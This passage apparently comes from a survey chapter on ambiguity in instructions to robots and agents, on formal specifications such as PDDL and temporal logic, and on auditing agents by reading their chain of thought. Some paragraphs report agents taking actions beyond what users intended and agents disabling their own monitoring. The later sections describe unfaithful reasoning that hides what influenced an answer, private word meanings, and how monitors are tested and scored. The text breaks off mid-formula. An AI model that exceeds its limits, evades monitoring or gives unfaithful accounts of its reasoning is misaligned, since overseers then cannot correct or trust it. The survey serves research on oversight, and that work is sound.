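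KnowNo took its list of objects from a separate detector or from the researchers. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) describes AmbResVLM, which works directly from the camera image. The model lists the objects that the instruction mentions, determines whether the instruction is ambiguous in this scene, and writes a question if it is. After the person replies, it marks the right object in the image, and a second program moves the arm.

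Chisari and colleagues tested it with a cup, a bowl and a loaf of bread, in 240 trials. Resolving ambiguity raised average success from 69.6% to 97.1%, compared with the best version of the same robot program without AmbResVLM. The size of the gap depended heavily on the scene:

| Scene | Without AmbResVLM | With AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Only one object of the kind | 97% | 98% |
| Other objects of the same colour | 95% | 98% |
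| Several objects of the kind, familiar one wanted | 77% | 95% |
| Several objects of the kind, different one wanted | 10% | 97% |

In the last kind of scene, a person might want the yellow cup although the robot had learned the task with a blue one. The comparison program nearly always chose the familiar object and could not take an answer into account. These trials produced almost four fifths of the total improvement, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of letting people tell a robot which object they mean.

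AmbResVLM was much worse at judging when to ask. On photographs of real rooms, only 48% of the instructions it flagged as ambiguous were ambiguous. Chisari and colleagues had balanced their test instructions between clear and ambiguous ones, so a robot that asked every time would have scored about 50% on this measure. The success rates above do not include the burden of asking, $c$. Needless questions do no harm if $c$ is zero, but they would matter to someone who had to answer many of them.

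### Agents that don't notice the gap

Software agents often have the opposite fault and carry on without asking. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers used such an agent over two weeks. In 203 conversations, the junior researchers reworded their query after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final query contained information that the first had lacked.

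Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in test questions, such as the period, the place or the exact technical term. Even one missing detail significantly reduced how well the reports met the user's needs. The citations remained about as accurate as before, so checking them would not reveal that a report had answered a different question. The agents often didn't recognise that a query was incomplete. When they did, they often went ahead anyway, and their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training.

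An agent can also finish a task in a way the user would have forbidden. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by checking separately whether agents completed a task and whether they stayed within its limits. It used 48 computer tasks, each written in seven versions. One version was complete, and each of the others made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. The study tested five models in four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's input and tools) in a total of 20,160 runs.

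Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and received no reply. Unclear context led agents to use about 66,600 more tokens per run. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits fell by 73 points. Leaving information out lowered overall success more than making it ambiguous did.

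Some of the 73-point fall was unavoidable because the test holds agents to rules that some versions never mention. But people often leave limits unstated, and an agent that can't guess them will cross them. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

Huang and colleagues estimate that answering their agents' questions could have helped them complete unfinished work but would not have prevented most constraint violations. A likely reason is that an agent can't continue without a missing goal but can continue without a missing limit. The rule for asking doesn't help an agent that has thought of only one reading, because its confidence in that reading is close to 1.

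Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to weigh the value of an answer. On the IN3 test set, it asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether a question was needed for about 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods asked about equally often but differed substantially in accuracy, so asking often does not guarantee good judgement. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions a test, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should. The IN3 accuracy figure counts every wrong decision equally, although failing to ask about a metal bowl can do far more harm than asking an unnecessary question about a soft drink.

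## What do formal representations offer instead, and can the two be combined?

An agent can ask about an ambiguity only if it notices it. Formal notation deals with the problem earlier, because whoever writes a formula has to choose one meaning before the agent starts work. A program can then use fixed rules to work out what follows from the formula, and can sometimes prove that a plan satisfies it. McCarthy wanted this kind of inference in 1958, and Cyc showed that writing the formulas by hand takes a lot of labour. Language models can now do much of that writing, so a designer can build an agent that takes instructions in English and plans in logic.

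### How a planning language works

A planning language describes the world as a set of facts and each action as a change to that set. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, picking something up might look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x ?place)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?place) (robot-at ?place) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on ?x ?place)) (not (hand-empty))))
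```

The names with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with particular objects. The precondition lists what must be true before the robot can act. The effect lists the facts that the action makes true and, after each "not", the facts that it makes false. If $s$ is the set of true facts, an action $A$ turns it into

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{Del}(A)) \cup \text{Add}(A),$$

where $\text{Del}(A)$ contains the facts that stop being true and $\text{Add}(A)$ the new ones. Every other fact stays as it was. Moving the red cup to a shelf then takes three actions:

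| Action | Facts that are true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `on(cup3, table1)`, `robot-at(table1)`, `hand-empty` |
| `pick-up(cup3, table1)` | `robot-at(table1)`, `holding(cup3)` |
| `go(table1, shelf1)` | `robot-at(shelf1)`, `holding(cup3)` |
| `put-down(cup3, shelf1)` | `robot-at(shelf1)`, `on(cup3, shelf1)`, `hand-empty` |

A planner finds such a sequence by trying actions whose preconditions hold, until it reaches a set of facts that contains the goal. If the robot starts with a sponge in its hand, `hand-empty` is missing, so the plan has to include putting the sponge down first, a step that a language model might omit. The same three descriptions also work for a vase, or for a cup and a vase together, without anyone writing a new procedure.

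PDDL requires someone to describe every relevant object and action beforehand, which Cohen and colleagues consider a drawback. The planner's guarantee also applies only to the world as described. If the cup slips out of the gripper, the planner's set of facts will still include `holding(cup3)` until a sensor report corrects it.

### "Until the floor is dry"

A basic PDDL goal describes how things should be at the end. "Do not enter the kitchen until the floor is dry" is about what happens on the way there. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, can express this. A formula in LTL is true or false of a whole sequence of moments. Besides "and", "or" and "not" (written $\neg$), it has operators for time:

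| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,p$ | $p$ is true at every moment from now on |
| $\mathbf{F}\,p$ | $p$ is true at some moment, now or later |
| $\mathbf{X}\,p$ | $p$ is true at the next moment |
| $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ | $q$ is true at some moment, and $p$ at every moment before it |

Let $k$ mean that the robot is in the kitchen and $d$ that the floor is dry. The obvious translation is $\neg k\,\mathbf{U}\,d$. Starting at moment $t$, this formula is true if

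$$\exists\, j \ge t:\; d \text{ holds at } j, \text{ and } \neg k \text{ holds at every } i \text{ with } t \le i < j.$$

The operator $\mathbf{U}$ is called strong "until" because of the first condition, which requires the floor to become dry at some point. If it never does, the formula is false even if the robot waits outside forever. Weak "until", written $\mathbf{W}$, drops this requirement:

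$$\neg k\,\mathbf{W}\,d \;=\; (\neg k\,\mathbf{U}\,d) \,\vee\, \mathbf{G}\,\neg k.$$

Suppose the floor is wet and the robot is in the hall. The two formulas differ in only one of these cases:

| What happens | Strong "until" | Weak "until" |
|---|---|---|
| The floor dries, then the robot goes in | True | True |
| The robot goes in before the floor has dried | False | False |
| The floor never dries and the robot stays out | False | True |
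| The floor dries, someone spills water, then the robot goes in | True | True |

The English sentence doesn't settle the third case. A parent who says it to a child is probably not promising that the floor will dry, so the weak version fits better. Someone who says "Stir until the sauce thickens" does expect it to thicken. A planner given the strong version has to get the floor dry, perhaps by switching on a fan from the hall, or report that it can't guarantee success, while a planner given the weak version can leave the robot in the hall forever.

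As the last row shows, both formulas also stop restricting the robot once the floor has been dry for a moment. If the speaker wanted to keep the robot off wet floors in general, the right formula is $\mathbf{G}(\neg d \rightarrow \neg k)$. The word "enter" is another problem, because a robot already standing in the wet kitchen makes $\neg k\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ false at once, although it hasn't entered anything. To allow for this, the writer needs a separate symbol for entering. Translating the ten-word sentence has now required three decisions that its speaker may never have thought about.

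A program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks progress. This one has three states, "waiting", "released" and "failed". It moves from "waiting" to "released" as soon as the floor is dry, and to "failed" if the robot is in the kitchen while the floor is still wet. A run satisfies the strong version if the automaton reaches "released", and the weak version if it never reaches "failed". The planner tracks this state along with facts about the world and looks for actions that satisfy the formula.

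A model checker instead starts from a finished description of how the robot can behave and searches it for a run that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample; otherwise, it has proved that every run in the description obeys the rule. The hospital staff who tested their delivery robot on sample cases could not get such a proof from any number of trials.

### What "dry" means to the program

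The formula doesn't specify when $d$ is true. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities, makes that step explicit. It replaces $d$ with a condition of the form $h(x) \ge 0$, where $x$ is what the sensors measure. If $m$ is a moisture reading in per cent and the designer chooses a cut-off of 5%, then

$$h(m) = 5 - m.$$

Under the formula, the robot may go in at 4.9% but not at 5.1%. A sensible cut-off depends on whether the speaker is worried about the robot slipping or about wheel marks, and the formula doesn't record which. If the sensor is next to the door and there is a puddle by the sink, a proof about $d$ remains valid, but the robot still drives into the puddle.

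Even the choice between `dry` and `wet` as the symbol can matter, because planners commonly treat any fact missing from their set as false. If the sensor breaks, the fact is missing in either case, so a robot that uses `dry` stays out, but one that uses `wet` goes in. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at Brown University, warns about the same confusion of missing with false, noting that a robot's failure to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book.

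All this is easy to overlook because `dry` looks like an English word. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, they describe what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does. In a passage reprinted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott complains that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He recommends calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes it understands something.

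The same test applies to the kitchen rule. If the rule is written as $\neg\text{G0033}\,\mathbf{U}\,\text{G0034}$, the planner produces exactly the same plan. To learn what G0034 means, a reader has to look up its definition, which compares one moisture reading with the number 5. The planner uses nothing else that people know about dry floors, whereas a language model that reads the word "dry" can use more of that knowledge. McDermott did not conclude that formal notation was useless, and he later led the group that designed PDDL.

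### Can people check a formula?

Researchers often recommend formal specifications on the grounds that people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except the papers' own authors. They then ran an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods. After some instruction and practice, each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team, and participants had to decide whether blue would always win if it followed the rules. They could answer "yes", "no, because no plan can follow these rules" or "no, because some plans that follow them lose". The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

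Participants were right 45% of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Those more familiar with formal methods did slightly better (correlation 0.28), but they were very confident whether or not they were right.

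The errors were also dangerous. People usually recognised valid rules, but they usually approved invalid ones too, which allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped once they found one winning plan, whereas a valid set of rules must make every plan win.

These results weaken the claim that formulas are easy to understand, but they don't show that English is easier. People did no better when the same rules were in English words, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. The hard part was probably working out everything that a set of rules permits. Practice might help, since the task was new to all the participants and even specialists rarely check rules by hand. But the rule sets were much shorter than those of any real system, according to Siu (quoted in MIT News, 2023).

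Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied more specific mistakes. They began after a robotics researcher made an error while introducing LTL in a talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. About half of the 57 students in one round confused strong and weak "until", as did nine of 11 in a later round. When translating English into LTL, students got 47% of answers wrong and researchers 28%. When translating LTL into English, they got about 23% and 15% wrong, respectively. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", which turns a standing rule into a rule about a single moment.

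Later methods are less demanding for people. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used a tool to build temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour. They understood the results, although some had trouble with constraints. This task was more limited than judging whether a set of rules is safe.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require people to read or write formulas. The user labels a few example runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and the program discards every candidate formula that doesn't fit. It then finds a run that satisfies some of the remaining formulas but not others, and asks the user to label it. For the kitchen rule, it could ask about a run in which the floor never dries and the robot waits outside. The user's answer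 determines whether "until" is strong or weak.

### From English to a formula to a plan

The most common way to combine natural language with formal representations is to have a language model translate an instruction into a formula and a conventional planner find a way to satisfy it. An early example, *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o to translate commands for a simulated drone into signal temporal logic (STL) and an optimiser to compute the flight path. For comparison, the same kind of language model also wrote the path directly.

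In the first test, the command was to reach a goal and avoid all obstacles. VernaCopter succeeded in all 50 trials. The direct planner reached the goal in 51% of its 45 trials and avoided collisions in 36%. In the second test, the drone had to fetch a key before reaching a treasure chest. VernaCopter again succeeded in all 50 trials, while the direct planner reached the chest in 4% and avoided collisions in 52%.

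Van de Laar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the ambiguity of English, but the first command was clear enough, and both systems received it. The direct planner had to write out coordinates that led around obstacles, which language models did badly at the time, while an optimiser is designed for such calculations. Each test also repeated a single command, so the perfect scores don't show how often the translation would succeed with varied instructions. Van de Laar and colleagues acknowledge that the system can produce a formula that no path satisfies even though the task is possible.

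VernaCopter received a list of objects and their positions, but LIMP, a system described in Quartey's thesis, has to find the objects itself. A language model writes a temporal-logic formula that contains descriptions of objects, such as a cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove. Vision models then search the robot's stored images for matching objects, and the planner treats anything the robot must avoid as a forbidden area on the map.

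Quartey and co-workers tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments and compared it with a planner based on SayCan, which uses a language model to list the steps. Nobody corrected the translations. The table shows the share of instructions for which each system produced a successful plan.

| Kind of instruction | Number | SayCan-based planner | LIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 75% | 79% |
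| Complex or indirect wording | 25 | 96% | 76% |
| Simple commands | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Complex timing | 37 | 35% | 65% |
| Timing and spatial descriptions | 39 | 38% | 79% |

LIMP's advantage came from instructions such as never going to the elevator after seeing the front desk, which do not fit naturally into a list of steps because the prohibition begins halfway through. LIMP did worse on indirect requests. In one, a person said they liked fruit and asked for something they would like on the yellow sofa. The robot has to choose a suitable fruit, and Quartey notes that LIMP's translation step was not designed for that. Both systems used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models would probably score higher.

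*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models translate natural language into temporal logic. It counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Their own small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
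| Sentences with nested timing conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. In its simplest form, it answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether there is a place to avoid and which one, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. Because the translator never writes text freely, every formula it produces is well formed, but one in five had the wrong meaning in the first test.

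Even at 97.2% accuracy, about 17 of the 599 rover commands are mistranslated, and some commands in the set involve explosives. A few of these errors may be defensible readings, since each sentence has only one reference formula. For example, Schön and colleagues include an instruction that whenever the robot is at street 5, it must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. Their formula uses strong "until", which also requires the robot to reach house 4. A translator that chose weak "until", which does not, would be marked wrong, though many speakers would accept its reading.

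### Why a wrong translation passes every check

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models handled most requirements well, but for one of them several models often wrote the "if-then" in the wrong direction. Suppose this happens to the rule "If the floor is wet, stay out of the kitchen." With $w$ for "the floor is wet", the correct formula and the reversed one are

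$$\mathbf{G}(w \rightarrow \neg k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}(\neg k \rightarrow w).$$

The reversed formula requires the floor to be wet whenever the robot is outside the kitchen. The robot may therefore drive across a wet floor, but it must be in the kitchen whenever the floor is dry.

A syntax checker will accept this formula because it is well formed. The planner will find a plan that satisfies it, and a model checker can prove that the plan does so. A monitoring program will report no violation as the robot skids across the kitchen. All these programs start from the formula and have no access to the original sentence or the speaker's intent, so their results are no evidence that the translation was right. The results may even do harm if someone sees the word "verified" and stops checking for errors.

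To catch the error, a check has to use something other than the formula. LIMP translates the automaton for its formula back into English statements and shows them to the user. This would probably expose the reversed rule, but it might not reveal the wrong kind of "until", since the most natural English for both kinds is the same sentence. The check also relies on the user reading carefully, and participants in the MIT experiment tended to approve what they were shown.

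VernaCopter can describe the planned path in words and have a language model compare the description with the original command. Alternatively, two models can translate the instruction independently, and a program can test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the program can produce a run that satisfies only one of them, and the user can decide whether that run is acceptable. Agreement is less informative, because different models can make the same mistake, as they did with the reversed "if-then". As with an ambiguous instruction, whether to ask the user depends on how much harm a wrong formula could do.

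### English with a fixed grammar

Another way to avoid translation errors is to restrict the English. In a controlled language, the grammar gives every permitted sentence exactly one formal meaning. Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich developed, attaches a phrase such as "on the tray" to the verb, so "The robot wipes the cup on the tray" can only mean that the wiping takes place on the tray. To specify the cup's location instead, a writer has to use "the cup that is on the tray". Word order determines the scope of quantifiers, so "Every visitor enters a room" allows a different room for each visitor. An ordinary program can do the translation and will give the same result every time.

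Writers of controlled English have to learn which sentences the grammar accepts, and a nurse with a new rule for the delivery robot may not have time. Reading it is a less obvious problem, because it looks like ordinary English. Someone who doesn't know the rule about "on the tray" may misread the sentence and never find out. McDermott's warning about names applies here to whole sentences.

Schön and colleagues' question-based translator lets people phrase their instructions as they like, but it can produce only formulas built from a catalogue of patterns. In their first test, the catalogue covered 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so the translator could not translate the other four correctly.

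### Mathematics as a test case

A designer can also let an agent reason freely in English and use formal methods only to check the result. Cohen and colleagues describe a robot system called CAPE in which a language model proposes the steps. If a step's preconditions don't hold, the system sends the model a description of the error and prompts it for a correction.

Mathematics is a good place to try this because it needs no sensors and its terms have exact definitions. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof, together with a separate system for geometry, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language with a small program that checks every step, so it could learn from huge numbers of its own attempts without people having to check them. But people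 had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, far longer than contestants get.

A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six new problems, reaching the gold-medal level. It worked in ordinary mathematical English throughout and kept to the contestants' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for a model that also wrote its proofs in English. The 2024 and 2025 systems differed in too many other ways to compare the two notations fairly, but the later results show that a model can find difficult proofs without a formal language. Human experts still had to grade these proofs, and such checking becomes a bottleneck when models produce long proofs of new results.

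In 2026, AI systems produced new results with proofs that Lean had checked. Nobody has to trust the model or follow its reasoning to accept such a proof.

Readers still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this convention can state the wrong theorem, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Lean also can't determine what a theorem means in practice, such as whether a result about an encryption method makes the systems that use it less safe.

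Mathematicians can settle their definitions once and use them for years, but a robot's formulas depend on facts that change while it works. The robot has to keep checking, for example, whether a floor it recorded as dry is still dry.

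## Can people audit an agent by reading its reasoning?

Most of an agent's work has no automatic checker like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. If a hospital's delivery robot arrives an hour late with urgent medicine, the staff have to work out why from its records. If the robot is a language agent, its records are English sentences that a nurse can read without an engineer's help, but they explain the delay only if they are faithful to how the robot made its decisions.

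### The case for readable agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue strongly for language agents on the grounds that anyone can find out what such an agent is trying to do by opening the file that holds its goals. They also think that a goal in English is harder to get wrong than a numerical reward. In one experiment they describe, researchers wanted a network to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The network learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. A language agent could have been given the goal "Put the red brick on the blue one", and a language model with ordinary common sense would not propose flipping the brick to achieve it.

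Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that nobody can read the language model itself. But they think we can explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, just as we explain other people's actions without knowing what their neurons are doing. Written plans are also easy to screen, since a weaker AI system could check each one before the agent acts. To illustrate the benefit, they start from an existing estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it. They calculate that language agents would lower this to 1.9% on cautious assumptions and 0.05% on bolder ones. They chose the size of the reductions themselves, so the figures express their argument in numbers but aren't evidence for it.

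They also argue that a language model that developed its own goals could hardly pursue them in secret, because it has no information that its output drives an agent and could carry out a long-term plan only by leaving notes in a memory that people can read. The point about memory still applies to agents whose only lasting memory is text. The first point no longer holds for current coding agents, because the model receives a description of the tools it controls.

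Korbak and colleagues make a more modest case, giving two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. The model needs to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones too, though training could remove this habit. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer, not for how its chain of thought looks, so the chain of thought can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

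Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. More training on results could let the wording drift away from English, and rewarding tidy or inoffensive reasoning could make it less faithful. They add that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety when the task didn't require the model to reason in writing. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, also warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity, and it asks for standards to measure monitorability.

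### Do the sentences keep their ordinary meaning?

Critics of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a sentence in an agent's file need not mean to the agent what it means to us. For example, a program could add "not" to every task when it stores it and remove the "not" when it reads the task back. The file would contain "Do not take the medicine to room 12", but the robot would take the medicine there, and an auditor who trusted the file would think the robot had the opposite of its actual goal.

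The two philosophers have replied that the stored sentences don't need their ordinary meaning, as long as someone can work out from how a particular agent is built a rule for translating its sentences into ours, which in this case means deleting "not".

This is a good reply when the odd meaning comes from the program around the language model, because a programmer can read that program. It is much weaker when the meaning comes from the model itself, because the rule isn't written out anywhere in its weights. An auditor would have to infer the translation from the model's behaviour and check it again after every update.

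Auditors now face a mild form of this problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites work by Schoen and co-workers, who saw leading models depart from standard English and use words in ways unnatural to human readers. When OpenAI published reasoning from agents that had disabled their own monitoring, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals, and readers have to trust that those interpretations are accurate.

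### What an audit needs

Davies and Bearman describe five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought. The same conditions apply when a nurse reads an agent's reasoning to find out why the medicine was late.

| Condition | How it could fail for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| The reasoning is in the text | The model settles on a route without writing anything about it |
| A person can read it | The key line uses "amber" in a sense that only the model has |
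| It is faithful | The robot writes that the lift was busy, but it would have waited anyway |
| The reader notices the problem | The explanation is there, among thousands of routine lines |
| It adds something to the record of actions | The log of doors and times already shows what went wrong |

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so if an early one fails, the later ones are irrelevant. An agent that acts on the formulas it records, as Shapiro's robot does, is faithful almost by construction, while an agent that uses a latent representation gives the nurse nothing to read. A language agent falls between these two, and how well it meets each condition has to be measured.

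### Measuring legibility

Davies and Bearman recommend measuring legibility with the scale from Emmons and colleagues, who use a language model to give each chain of thought two grades.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or not in the language of the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, though small pieces make sense | Just a few of the steps |
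| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | Everything needed to reach the answer |

Researchers graded the reasoning of five models from 2025 on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average legibility was between 97% and 100% of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, and GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a final solution that its reasoning had never mentioned. The models are now more than a year old, and the reasoning behind correct exam answers may not resemble that of an agent halfway through a long job.

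The scale is probably better at detecting gibberish than private meanings. "Room 12 is amber, so I will go there last" reads well, and a grader could give it a 4 without knowing what the model means by "amber".

### Planting a cue

Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can look up the model's true reasons and compare them with the written ones. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The model may have settled on its answer first and then written a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words have little to do with that computation. Or the exact choice of words may carry information that a reader cannot see.

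In the best-known test for justifications written after the fact, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that favors a wrong answer, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". If the model switches to A, the cue probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should include the cue as a reason.

Models often fail this test. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Chen and co-workers (2025), among others, for the finding that hints can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that ordinary models rarely mentioned the cue. Models trained to reason at length mentioned it more often, though this varied a lot with the type of cue. When a reasoning model produced both a response that mentioned the cue and one that didn't,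 the one that didn't was shorter in 69% to 82% of pairs, depending on the model.

Shorter reasoning is not necessarily less faithful. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write less. Even when the chain of thought was up to 70% shorter, another model could usually tell from it that the answer had shifted to suit the user's opinions, since such an influence can be stated in one sentence. Cues in medical questions became harder to detect, but mainly under the heaviest compression.

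Some of these shortened chains of thought left the cue out. Others presented it as agreement, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The colleagues' opinion had led the model to choose C, but the text presents it as confirming an answer the model had worked out itself. A test that only searches for a mention of the cue would count this reasoning as faithful.

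Agents read emails, web pages and messages from strangers, any of which can contain biasing cues. Lewis-Lim and colleagues put some of their cues in such material, including Slack messages and browsing histories. Before any training for brevity, these indirect cues made the answer they pointed to about 25 percentage points more likely. This weakens one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's two reasons for not being much troubled by cue tests, which was that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt. Their other reason was that they could not reproduce an early result with GPT-4.

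Cue tests have a different weakness. As models improve, cues change their answers less often, which leaves few switched answers to examine. So a model may pass because it has become harder to mislead, even if its reasoning is no more faithful.

### Editing and rewording the text

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought itself. Researchers cut it off early or insert a mistake, have the model continue from the altered text, and compare the new answer with the old one. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the model probably didn't depend on the text. However, the answer may also stay the same because the model noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it, which would be a sign of good reasoning.

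*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted thoughts, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", in models' reasoning. The planted thoughts strongly affected the answers, but the models seldom disclosed this influence. When the thoughts were extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed them in 1.0% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1%. With plausible thoughts, the rates rose to 14.2% and 35.3%. Someone relying on the model's own account would usually have missed the cause, even though it was obvious in the raw reasoning.

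Researchers test for information hidden in the wording by having another model paraphrase the chain of thought and letting the original model continue from the paraphrase. If the original model does worse, the exact words helped it in a way that their ordinary meaning doesn't explain. This test should also expose some private meanings. For example, if the model uses "amber" to stand for something specific, replacing it with "orange" may remove information the model was using.

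### Predicting what the model will do next

The most practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one task, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, perhaps one who is older. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should show what the first model's decision depended on, so the predictor should guess more accurately with it.

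If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. For one model that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested in this way, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, a score of about 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11% and 37%. Explanations helped the predictor for every model, and the results were similar when it read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanation helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, although any sensible explanation would have provided most of the benefit.

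Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have seen no sign that sex mattered. Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, where they scored 6% on average, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

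A low score doesn't always mean that the explanation was false. If a model answers the same question differently from run to run, even an accurate explanation can't fully predict its answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw this in a model that diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from glucose levels. After the model was trained to be brief, it still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and its score fell from 77% to 12%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. The tasks in Mayne and colleagues' study had only two possible answers, so its scores may not apply to an agent's plans.

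Researchers have begun to test the measures of faithfulness themselves. Gur-Arieh and co-workers (2026) constructed tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed, so that they could compare each measure with a known answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that training models to do well on one measure doesn't reliably improve their results on others. A better score on one faithfulness test therefore doesn't show that a model's reasoning is more faithful in general.

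### Scoring a monitor

Researchers can also score monitorability directly by testing whether a monitor detects a particular influence or kind of misbehaviour. The simplest score, used in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), multiplies the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0.

When the test uses planted cues, there is a complication. Some models would have given the cued answer anyway, and nobody can tell which individual answers the cue caused. Guan and co-workers (2025) proposed a correction, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues set out in full. Let $p_1$ be the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. At least a fraction

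$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the cued answers must be due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share $d$ of the cued answers, and correctly leaves alone a share $s_1$ of the other responses with the cue and $s_0$ of the responses without it, then

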